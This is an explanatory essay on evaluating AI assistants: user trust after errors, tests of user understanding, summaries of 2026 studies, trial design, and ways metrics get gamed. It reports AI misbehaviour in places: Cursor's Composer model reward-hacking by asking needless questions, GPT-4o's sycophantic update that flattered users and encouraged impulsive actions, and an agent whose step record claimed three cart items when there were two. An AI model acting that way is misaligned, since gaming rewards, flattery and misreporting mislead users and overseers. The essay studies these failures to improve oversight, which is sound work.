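In marketing research, the "service recovery paradox" is the idea that customers whose problem a company handles well can end up more loyal than customers who never had a problem. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) suggests something similar about chatbots, citing research that found repairing a breach in human relationships sometimes deepened trust.

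A user can have good reason to delegate more after an error, even though the assistant now seems less reliable. Suppose a traveller has seen 19 good bookings, puts the chance of a bad one at 1 in 21, and expects a bad one to waste two hours. The expected loss is 5.7 minutes per booking. Then a booking goes wrong, and the assistant helps to put it right in 20 minutes. The estimated chance of an error rises to 2 in 22, but if the traveller now expects an error to waste only 20 minutes, the expected loss falls to 1.8 minutes. This argument only works for errors that someone can put right.

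There is little evidence for AI assistants. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than error-free agents. That is the right comparison, but people may see an agent as capable without trusting it with a payment. Sen and Lee also cite robot research in which a demonstrated improvement raised trust above its initial level. This doesn't establish the paradox because there was no error-free group, and trust might have risen further if nothing had gone wrong. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, average trust after the repair was still lower than before the error.

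Drop-out can easily create a false paradox, in which an error seems to have done some good. Suppose a fifth of users leave after an error, and delegation among those who stay rises from 60% to 70%. The average over everyone is then 56%, counting those who left as zero. A company that wants to claim the paradox should include the users who left and show that its affected users ended up above similar users who met no error. For now, handling errors well is worth doing because it limits the harm, but there is no good evidence that it generally leaves assistants more trusted than if they had made no error.

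### Staged errors and errors in logs

Yocco recommends staging errors in a laboratory, for instance by having an agent order two items instead of one or buy shares without approval. Researchers can then watch how participants react, how they try to correct the error and whether the assistant's response restores their trust. Researchers also know exactly when the error happened, and they can randomly choose which participants encounter one, so the groups with and without errors should otherwise be similar.

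Laboratory studies usually measure recovery over a very short period, though. Sessions in the betting experiment averaged 6.7 minutes, and conversations with Drew lasted about 15 minutes. That is too little time to learn whether someone will trust an assistant again next month. Paid participants also have little reason to leave, so these studies don't capture leaving, one of the most important reactions to an error.

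Logs cover months of real use with real consequences, but errors don't occur at random. People who use an assistant more, or give it harder tasks, will encounter more errors, and those who notice them may be more careful to begin with. Matching users on past behaviour removes only the differences that the team has recorded. Some comparison users will also have noticed errors without reporting them, which makes the effect of an error look smaller. A fault that affected some users by chance, for instance because their requests went to one broken server, is the closest thing to a random experiment.

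Logs can also show how long an error lasted, which Yocco calls the time to resolution. A team might find that users who got their money back within an hour went back to using the assistant as they had before, while those who waited a week did not. But the errors fixed quickly may have been smaller, so the team should compare only errors of the same type and with the same stakes.

A company can combine the two approaches without causing any errors. When the assistant makes a mistake in normal use, the software can randomly choose between two responses, such as a plain correction and a correction with an explanation. Every user gets the mistake repaired, and the team can compare how often users in each group check the assistant's work, delegate tasks to it and stop using it over the following weeks. The team can then tell which response works better, but not how much the error itself reduced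 trust.

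## User understanding: testing what people know about the work

A traveller can trust the assistant, accept the right flight and never undo anything, and still not know that the hotel now expects them on the wrong day. Override rates, reversal rates and trust ratings don't reveal gaps like this, so a team has to test what users know. There are three things to test, and a user can know one without knowing the others:

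- The result is what now exists or has changed, such as a seat on the 2:30 p.m. flight.
- The process is what the assistant did to get there, including choices it made along the way, such as searching only for non-stop flights.
- The limits are the situations in which the assistant is likely to fail, such as bookings that cross a time zone.

Users can get a task done without knowing the assistant's limits. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The tasks were simple and most attempts succeeded, but participants' expectations often didn't match what the agents could do.

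### Five tests and how to score them

| Test | What it mainly measures | Sample item for the flight errand | A fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain in your own words | Result | "How has your journey changed?" | Leaves at 2:30 p.m. instead of 10:05 a.m. and reaches the hotel late |
| Recall the plan after it is hidden | Process | "List the steps you just approved." | All four steps |
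| Predict what the assistant will do | Limits | "The only seat left costs $300 more. What will the assistant do?" | Whatever the assistant does when the team tries it |
| Find the planted error | Result or process | A copy of the plan with the wrong date in the hotel message | Points to the date and says what it should be |
| Modify the work without help | Result and process | "The assistant is offline. Move the trip to tomorrow." | Changes the flight, then tells the hotel and the human assistant |

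A simple scoring scheme gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Two people should score a sample of the answers separately to check that they agree.

Users can easily fake an explanation, even unintentionally, by repeating the assistant's wording. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) argues that repeating a model's sentence doesn't show that a writer understands it. Writers show some understanding when they reject a mistaken revision of the sentence, even if they can't say why it is wrong, or when they apply the idea to a new case. The test should therefore hide the assistant's text and change some detail of the situation.

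A recall test needs two scores, one for the share of the assistant's steps that the user remembers and one for the share of the user's listed steps that really happened. Suppose the assistant took four steps and a traveller lists three: the new flight, the message to the hotel and a taxi booking that was never made. The traveller has recalled 2 of the 4 real steps (50%), and 2 of the 3 listed steps are real (67%). The false memory of the taxi may cause more trouble than the forgotten steps, since the traveller will expect the taxi to be waiting. Even perfect recall is limited evidence of understanding, because someone can remember "cancel the old booking" without realising that the cancellation is irreversible.

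To score users' predictions, the team has to run each case several times to see what the assistant does. The test should also include about as many failures as successes. If the assistant succeeds in 90% of the cases, a user who always predicts success will score 90% without knowing anything about its limits.

To measure understanding, a planted-error test (an earlier section describes how to run one safely) should include both errors visible in the text and errors that users can find only by comparing the assistant's claims with the evidence. The modification test takes longest, but it comes closest to what users must do to repair the assistant's work after it fails.

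### Comparing self-rated and tested understanding

Asking "How well do you understand this, from 1 to 5?" is cheap, but nobody can say what test score a 4 should correspond to. It is better to have users answer ten questions and then, before they see their marks, estimate how many they got right. Both numbers are then on the same scale:

overestimate = expected score − tested score

| Traveller | Expected score | Tested score | Overestimate |
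|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The travellers' estimates of their scores were too high or too low by an average of 2.5 points. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the average overestimate is zero and the group looks well calibrated. A report should give both averages and the number of people like traveller A, who are confident and mostly wrong, because they have little reason to check anything.

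Low scorers tend to look overconfident even when they aren't, because some of them were just unlucky with the questions. To avoid this, the team can sort people by their score on half of the questions and calculate the overestimate from the other half.

### Finished notebooks that their authors could not explain

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared understanding directly with completion. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants' employer had used the same task to assess job applicants.

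The dataset described how employees worked but had no label showing who had left. The instructions mentioned this, and participants had to construct a substitute. Without intervention, the agent typically built the substitute from the same data it then used for prediction. For instance, if it labelled everyone with few meetings as a leaver and then predicted leavers from their number of meetings, the model would look highly accurate but would not show who actually leaves. Data scientists call this mistake label leakage.

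Two researchers graded each notebook, a document that combines code, results and commentary, for completeness and validity. They assessed understanding from interviews and from what participants said while working, using five questions:

1. Can the participant recall which model the notebook uses?
2. Do they know what the substitute label consists of?
3. Do they know which data the model uses to make its predictions?
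4. Do they understand that the real label was missing?
5. Do they know whether the model has label leakage?

Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and a question didn't apply if the participant hadn't reached the stage it covered. Two had done too little to be assessed, leaving 18 participants.

The seven participants with high understanding had notebooks that were 30.4% complete on average, compared with 76.1% for the other eleven (*p* = 0.015). The high-understanding group's work was somewhat more valid, 62% to 51%, but that difference could be due to chance. Two designers finished every required part but scored 0% on understanding. One of them sent the agent only two prompts, the first with the whole brief and the second to ask whether the result met the requirements. A data scientist scored 100% on understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

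Expertise helped, but it didn't guarantee understanding. People with more data-science experience averaged 51% and the rest averaged 22%, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of the models had label leakage, and none of the 11 people who built them noticed it.

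Participants who trusted AI more before the session tended to be more confident in their output afterwards (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were not measurably more complete or valid. Many of the novices also overestimated how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. They had been describing their normal work, which may partly explain the gap. Participants who were observed to be more involved tended to understand more (correlation 0.73) but to have less complete notebooks (−0.59).

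Afterwards, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% objected that the analysis left out employees who didn't use Copilot. Nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative relationship when correlations around −0.005 showed practically no relationship. Finding that error required comparing the text with the numbers.

Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They studied 20 people from one company, who did one task with one agent and rated their own expertise. The 30-minute limit may have created much of the trade-off between finishing and understanding, since job applicants had several days for the same task. With another two hours, more people might have both finished their work and read it. The scores are also not fully comparable, because participants who had built less were asked fewer questions. But the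 two designers are enough to show that a finished task is not evidence that the user understands it.

### Learning from code that AI wrote

A randomised experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect, because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to use Trio, a programming library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults in code, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

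The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill people most need for checking an assistant's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked about that code took about 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable participants may have chosen the approaches with higher scores.

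Other experiments have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The effect of AI use on understanding therefore varies, so a team needs to test the way its own users work.

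These experiments mostly measured what people had learned about a subject. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understood the particular code they had just produced. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then altered all three programs, for example by changing a number by one or reversing a condition, and asked participants to find the changes. The researchers had not mentioned this test in advance, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

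On average, participants found 11% more changes in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with the chatbot, and they finished the search 20% faster. Understanding was significantly lower among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better, so a survey alone would have understated the difference. The programs were very short, and the researchers suggest studying larger systems.

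People may understand their work less well when they delegate it to an agent than when they work with a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse than those who used a chatbot on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

### Better writing from an assistant that people liked less

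User ratings can favour the wrong design. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an assistant that made them specify the reader, purpose and structure before it wrote a draft. The others had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

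The assistant with the extra questions raised the scores of first briefs by about 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or 0.29 standard deviations. People who had used it also wrote slightly better second briefs, after the questions were removed, but they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. A company choosing by helpfulness ratings would therefore have picked the design that led to worse briefs.

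The ratings may also reflect the time the extra questions added. The first brief took 27.8 minutes with them and 16.4 without, and some users would reasonably accept a slightly worse brief to save 11 minutes. An AI model graded the writing, though the researchers calibrated it against human ratings.

Three days later, the Microsoft researchers asked participants what each brief had been about, and found some evidence that those who had answered the extra questions remembered better. The test was easy because an answer counted as correct if it named either of the two topics, in case people had mixed up the order. Participants could pass without remembering any of the recommendations. Only 159 people replied, although the response rate was similar in both groups. The group with the extra questions had also spent longer on the first brief, which might have improved their memory regardless of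 the questions' content.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had written with a language model were less able to quote their own text immediately afterwards than people who had written without one. In another experiment, by Barcaui, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT while studying did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had used traditional methods. Few people need to quote their reports word for word, so a workplace test should cover the main recommendation, the reasons for it and the figures it depends on.

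### When users read the agent's record

Many agents show a record of their steps so that users can check what the agents did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in three studies using Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

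In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In a different task, according to the record, the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the record, but the cart held only two.

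The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. They may well have understood the process in outline, but an outline doesn't show errors such as taking a price from the wrong page.

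In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new design that linked the checklist to the full record. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original and 77.1% with the new design, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new design may have saved time, since people who caught an error took about 230 seconds with it and 271 with the original.

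The new design also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the original display. These averages come from 11 cases per display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. People may have been more confident because the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. A team that adds explanations to its assistant should test whether users catch more errors, because a survey might show only that they feel better informed.

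### Do users need to understand what they delegate?

People delegate work so that they don't have to think about it. Someone who hires an accountant doesn't need to know tax law. Understanding also takes time, and if users must study every step an assistant takes, it may save them no work. On this view, a low score on an understanding test may only mean that delegation is working.

The objection is convincing for the process, but less so for the result, because a traveller still needs to know when the flight leaves. It is weakest for the assistant's limits, because users need some idea of where the assistant fails before they can decide what to delegate.

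How much users need to know depends partly on the stakes and on whether someone will have to change the work later. A rough rule is that learning about a piece of work is worthwhile when:

time needed to understand it < (chance of an error × share of the loss avoided × cost of the error) + (chance of a later repair × time saved on the repair)

Suppose 4% of calendar entries are wrong, each error wastes one minute, and a user who understood the entry would avoid half of that loss. Understanding then saves about one second per entry. Now suppose the assistant builds a budget spreadsheet, again with a 4% chance of a serious error, but one that would waste five hours. Avoiding half of that loss saves six minutes on average. If there is also a 50% chance that the user will have to change the spreadsheet later, and understanding it would save an hour, that adds 30 minutes. The user should be willing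 to spend up to 36 minutes learning how the spreadsheet works, mostly because they may have to change it later.

The assistant may be able to do the repair itself. As an earlier section reported, the agent that wrote a piece of code also opened about 70% of the verified fixes to it. This makes the user's understanding less valuable, but someone still has to notice the fault, describe it and judge whether the fix worked. One participant in the study by Ma and colleagues found it hard to return to work that AI had built from the start because he hadn't explored the data himself.

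Responsibility is a separate reason to understand the work. An accountant answers for the accounts and can explain them later, but when an AI assistant prepares a report, the person who presents it usually has to answer for it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that a named author answer for each conclusion in a scientific paper. It argues that researchers who let AI interpret their results have only testimony, or someone else's word, for what the results mean. In a company, it may be enough for one responsible person to understand a spreadsheet's formulas, rather than everyone who receives it.

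The amount of testing can follow the four levels of stakes used in the event log:

| Stakes | Example | What the user should know | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | A suggested title for a private note | Nothing in particular | No test |
| Operational | An itinerary sent to a colleague | The result | One question to a small sample of users |
| Consequential | A flight booking or a client report | The result, the main choices and the common failures | Explanation, recall and prediction questions to a larger sample |
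| High-stakes | A payroll run or a model that affects people's jobs | The result, the process and the limits | Planted errors and an unaided repair, for everyone responsible, before the assistant may act alone |

If the user will have to defend or maintain the work, the team should test at the next level up.

### Keeping the burden of testing low

A two-minute quiz after each of 10,000 errands would take up 333 hours of users' time. Most people would soon start clicking through it, as they do with permission prompts. Testing a random sample costs far less. The number of people needed to estimate the share who pass, within a margin *e* at the 95% level, is at most:

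*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ *e*²

To estimate the share of users who can answer a question about the work correctly, a team needs about 96 people for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and about 384 for 5 points, at 95% confidence. A two-minute quiz for 384 people takes less than 13 hours of their combined time. The team can also divide a long test among users. If each of 400 people answers two questions out of ten, every question gets about 80 answers. This is enough to find out which parts of the work people misunderstand, but two answers per person are too few to score individuals.

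The sample size should be the number of completed tests. The report should also state how many people declined the test, as with the prompts that ask why someone undid an action, because users who skip the test may be the same ones who skip reading the plan.

Inexperienced users deserve a larger share of the sample because their misunderstandings leave fewer traces in the log. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations. Among the least skilled users, only 12% of failures were visible in the conversation, compared with 59% among the most skilled. The comparison is partly circular, since questioning the assistant's answers counted as a sign of skill and also makes failures visible. Even so, a team that reads only complaints and corrections will learn little about users who never question the answers.

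Tests can also change what they measure. Users who expect questions will read more carefully. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz was coming, so they may have scored higher than people at work, who expect no quiz. A surprise test better reflects normal use, but users should first have agreed in general to take part in research. A test may also make people more careful for some time afterward, so the team should mark tested users in the log, as it does after an audit.

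A company can also design a tool so that users think about a task before AI helps them. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a writing tool that made AI available only after the user had engaged with the task. In an experiment with 398 people, those who used this tool spent more time writing but less time on a later task of finding errors in passages, and their total time did not increase. They also had the highest accuracy relative to the time they spent looking for errors. Because that score depends on speed as well as accuracy, they may not have found more errors. A team that tries this design should count the errors its users find and report the time separately.

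## Using the measures together to make decisions

A team can't run every test described so far on every assistant, and it doesn't need to. Which tests to run depends mostly on what the assistant may do without asking and how much damage a mistake could cause.

### Choosing a small set

Time and completion belong in every set. A few further measures are usually enough:

| What the assistant does | Low stakes | High stakes |
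|---|---|---|
| Suggests or proposes | Rejection and edit rates | Catch rate, false-alarm rate and understanding of the assistant's limits |
| Acts after confirmation | Override and reversal rates | Catch rate at the confirmation step, audited error rate and understanding of the result |
| Acts alone | Reversal rate and a small audit of untouched actions | Audited error rate, harm per error, and whether users find planted errors in the list of finished actions |

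An assistant that only proposes meeting times never executes anything, so it has no reversal rate. If people use an assistant every week, the team should also track how much they delegate to it after an error.

Lee sorts measures by four questions: what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, and what changed over time. A team can use these questions to find gaps in its set of measures. For the flight assistant, audited completion and time cover what happened, overrides and the catch rate cover how people used the AI, harm-weighted reversals cover what went wrong, and delegation after an error covers what changed over time.

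Lee also pairs each measure with a response to a bad result. For example, if users accept too many wrong recommendations, the team can have them practise on a collection of the assistant's failures, or require a second check before they accept a high-risk recommendation. This suggests that a team can keep the set small by dropping any measure whose results would not change what the team does.

The event log can supply some measures daily: clock time, recorded completion, overrides, edits, interruptions, questions asked per errand and one-day reversals. Reversals over the full window, departures and audited error rates change more slowly, so checking them monthly is enough. Catch rates, understanding and trust ratings need separate studies, perhaps every few months and after each major release.

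Daily figures help a team notice that something has broken, but they produce many false alarms. If a team watches ten unrelated rates and reacts whenever one leaves its usual 95% range, it will react on about 40% of days when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Baselines and randomised trials

A baseline should cover several ordinary weeks, including any regular busy period such as the end of the month. The team should record it separately for each type of task and autonomy mode before anything changes. Even then, a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because users gain experience and bring different tasks.

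A randomised trial avoids most of this. The software assigns each user to the old or new version at random and keeps them on that version. Assigning each action separately would be a mistake, because a user who saw an error in one version might start checking the other version's work too. If colleagues repair one another's work, the team should assign whole departments. The trial must last at least as long as the reversal window, and the analysis should include people who stopped using the assistant.

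To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 95% level, the number of actions needed for each version is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall in the reversal rate from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 actions per version. One user's actions tend to resemble each other, so the team has to multiply that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of actions per user and *r* is the correlation between one user's actions. With 20 actions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the team needs about 13,100 actions, or 660 users, per version.

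Large differences can be detected with far fewer people. If one version's users catch 20% of planted errors and the other's catch 60%, about 25 people per version would be enough, with each person shown one error. A company with too few users to measure small changes in reversals may still be able to run a useful planted-error test.

### Two versions that both complete 90% of their tasks

Suppose a trial gives two versions of an assistant 1,000 tasks each. Both complete 90% of them, and both make 50 errors. Version A takes four minutes of the user's time per task, and its users catch 20% of the errors. Version B shows the evidence for each choice, takes six minutes, and its users catch 60%.

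Anyone who looked only at speed and completion would choose A. But A's users accept 40 errors and B's accept 20. B costs 2,000 more minutes and stops 20 more errors, so it pays for itself if an accepted error costs more than 100 minutes:

break-even cost of an error = extra minutes ÷ extra errors caught = 2,000 ÷ 20 = 100

| Cost of one accepted error | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,200 minutes | 6,600 minutes |
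| 100 minutes | 8,000 minutes | 8,000 minutes |
| 300 minutes | 16,000 minutes | 12,000 minutes |

This assumes that correcting a caught error takes no time. If it takes 10 minutes, B's 20 extra catches add 200 minutes. B's users may also reject more correct results. If they reject 40 more, at five minutes each, that adds another 200 minutes, and the break-even time rises to 120 minutes.

The 100-minute figure is also uncertain because the catch rates come from only 50 errors per version. The 95% interval for the difference between the rates runs from about 22 to 58 percentage points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 70 to 180 minutes. The choice is clear if an error wastes five minutes or five hours, but the team needs more data if it wastes about two hours.

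Reversals can change which assistant is the better choice. Suppose users later find and undo half of the errors they accepted, and each reversal takes 30 minutes. The average accepted error then does less harm, and B is the better choice only if an error that nobody finds does harm equivalent to more than 170 minutes of lost time. A's users would undo 20 actions and B's would undo 10, so B would also have the lower reversal rate. The team shouldn't count this as a separate benefit of B, because the calculation already includes those errors.

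User understanding can shift the comparison in B's favor. Suppose users later have to change 100 of the 1,000 results, and each change takes 30 minutes less if they understand the result. If 40% of A's users and 70% of B's can make such a change without help when tested, B saves 900 minutes more than A. Its net extra time falls from 2,000 minutes to 1,100, and the original break-even point falls from 100 minutes to 55.

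The calculation has to be repeated when the model improves. If both versions made only 10 errors in 1,000 tasks, B would stop four more errors than A, and a missed error would have to waste 500 minutes to justify the extra reading. Careful review becomes harder to justify as errors become rarer, unless the remaining ones are serious.

The team can also use different versions for different tasks. Suppose an accepted error loses the team 600 minutes in 100 of the tasks and 20 minutes in the other 900. The average loss is 78 minutes, which favours A. But using B for just the 100 serious tasks adds 200 minutes of work and stops two more errors, saving 1,200 minutes. Using it for the other 900 would add 1,800 minutes to save 360. The best choice is B for the serious tasks and A for the rest, which the team would miss if it looked only at the average over all tasks.

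### Deciding in advance what each result will trigger

The team should write down its main measure, the limits on the other measures and what it will do for each possible result before it sees any data, because people who have spent months building version B will be tempted to find a reason to release it. In the example, the team might agree to release B if the total cost is lower and the share of users who leave rises by no more than one percentage point.

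Once the assistant is in use, a set of rules for the flight errand could look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval for booking reversals lies above 5% | Require confirmation for bookings and read the reasons for the reversals |
| The override rate leaves its normal range in either direction | Break the rate down by task and user group, then read 30 plans |
| Users catch fewer than half of the planted errors | Allow no further autonomy and redesign the plan |
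| Users delegate as much as before an error, but the fault remains | Tell them about the fault and restrict the tasks it affects |
| The assistant pays the wrong person once | Stop automatic payments until someone finds the cause |

The numbers are illustrative, and a team should set its own based on its baseline and the harm errors would cause. The last rule has no rate because a team should act on misdirected payments before there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Each rule needs a named person who can carry it out without approval from anyone whose bonus depends on the launch.

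Yocco recommends increasing autonomy in phases. The assistant starts by making proposals, then prepares actions for confirmation, and finally acts alone on selected tasks. He would choose those tasks by looking for high rates of clicking "Proceed" and low rates of undoing in the confirmation phase. This order makes sense because each phase produces data while users can still refuse. But users who approve everything without reading produce the same rates, so the team should add an audit and a planted-error test before a task moves to the final phase.

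### Combinations and what they probably mean

Two measures together can rule out explanations that either would leave open.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides, and users catch few planted errors | Users approve without reading, or can't recognise the errors | Show them the missed errors again |
| Few overrides, and users catch most planted errors | The proposals are mostly good | Audit a small sample of accepted proposals |
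| Falling reversals and falling use | Dissatisfied users have left | Calculate the rate for people present in both periods |
| Falling reversals, steady use and a rising audited error rate | Users have stopped checking, or can't find the undo button | Ask test users to reverse a clearly wrong action |
| Falling overrides and rising reversals | Users now object after the action instead of before it | Look for a confirmation step that someone removed |
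| Rising overrides and a steady audited error rate | Preferences, tasks or the interface have changed | Compare what users did with what the assistant had proposed |
| High trust and poor understanding of limits | Users will probably over-rely where the assistant is weak | Plant errors in those kinds of task |

When reversals and use fall together, the lower reversal rate deserves particular suspicion because it looks like good news. As with overrides, the rate can fall simply because the least satisfied users have left.

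The meanings in the table are starting points. For example, overrides can rise while the error rate stays steady because users have become better at spotting errors or because their preferences have changed. A planted-error test would distinguish between these explanations.

### How each measure can be gamed

When a bonus or a launch depends on a measure, people can improve the figure without improving the assistant. Training a model on the measure can have the same result.

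The reversal rate is the easiest measure to manipulate. A company can lower it by hiding the undo button, shortening the observation window or making the assistant choose irreversible actions more often, so a report should cover all three.

An assistant can lower its override rate by asking needless questions. If it asks about the seat, airline and departure time before proposing a flight, the traveller has few reasons left to reject the plan but has done much of the work. This happened to Cursor, which trains its Composer model on feedback from real use. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The company writes that the rate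 of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

Some questions are useful, so the assistant shouldn't aim to ask none. Yocco suggests that a healthy agent asks for help in 5% to 15% of tasks, and that more than 90% of those tasks should then succeed. An agent could stay within that range by asking easy questions and guessing at hard ones. A better check is the share of questions whose answers changed what the assistant did. If travellers nearly always confirm what the assistant already planned, most of the questions were probably unnecessary.

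A warm apology after an error may raise the user's next trust rating even if the assistant repeats the error a week later. It is harder for wording to change how often errors recur, how often users check the assistant's work or how much they delegate to it. The company can also inflate trust ratings by sending its questionnaire only after successful errands, which a random schedule prevents.

Coaching can raise scores on an understanding test. If the test always asks for the departure time, a designer can print it in large type and leave everything else unclear. Teaching users to find the departure time is worthwhile, but the score no longer reflects what they know about the rest. Drawing questions from a large pool makes coaching harder.

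Even human audits can fail this way. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An audit should include some items with known answers so the team can tell whether its reviewers are reading the work.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well with users in testing, but it made the model sycophantic and turned out to be harmful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model exploits quirks in the people who judge its answers instead of giving better answers. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

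OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed.

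Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it chose the users' positive signals over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Press reports suggest that the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the winning version did well because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI writes that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to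 a good result from a user trial than to the judgement of people who had examined the model's behaviour.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would change how it approves models:

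- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- The launch process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Spot checks by experienced testers will carry more weight.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Release notes will describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

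OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users tire of, but it won't help if a user remains pleased with an assistant that encouraged a bad decision. The ability to block a launch is therefore the more important change.

Override and reversal rates would probably not have revealed the problem either, since people rarely object when an assistant agrees with them. A more direct test would be to have users state false beliefs or unwise plans and count how often the model goes along with them. OpenAI later deliberately reduced sycophancy, and VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5 and that many users found the new model's changes jarring.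 A fall in ratings after such a change is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has become worse.

Measures of repeat use can be misleading for a related reason. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that testing for retention could favour an assistant that teaches users less in each session, so they have to come back. The essay also says the danger is limited because an A/B test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update, and its author doubted that such tests had shaped models much when it was written. The risk is greater when developers train a model directly on user reactions, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up data.

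### Should there be a single score?

A manager choosing between two versions has to rank them, and a combined score makes the ranking explicit. Without one, people can emphasise whichever measure supports the version they already prefer. A single number is also easy to follow over time, and choosing the weights forces a team to discuss how much speed it would give up for fewer accepted errors.

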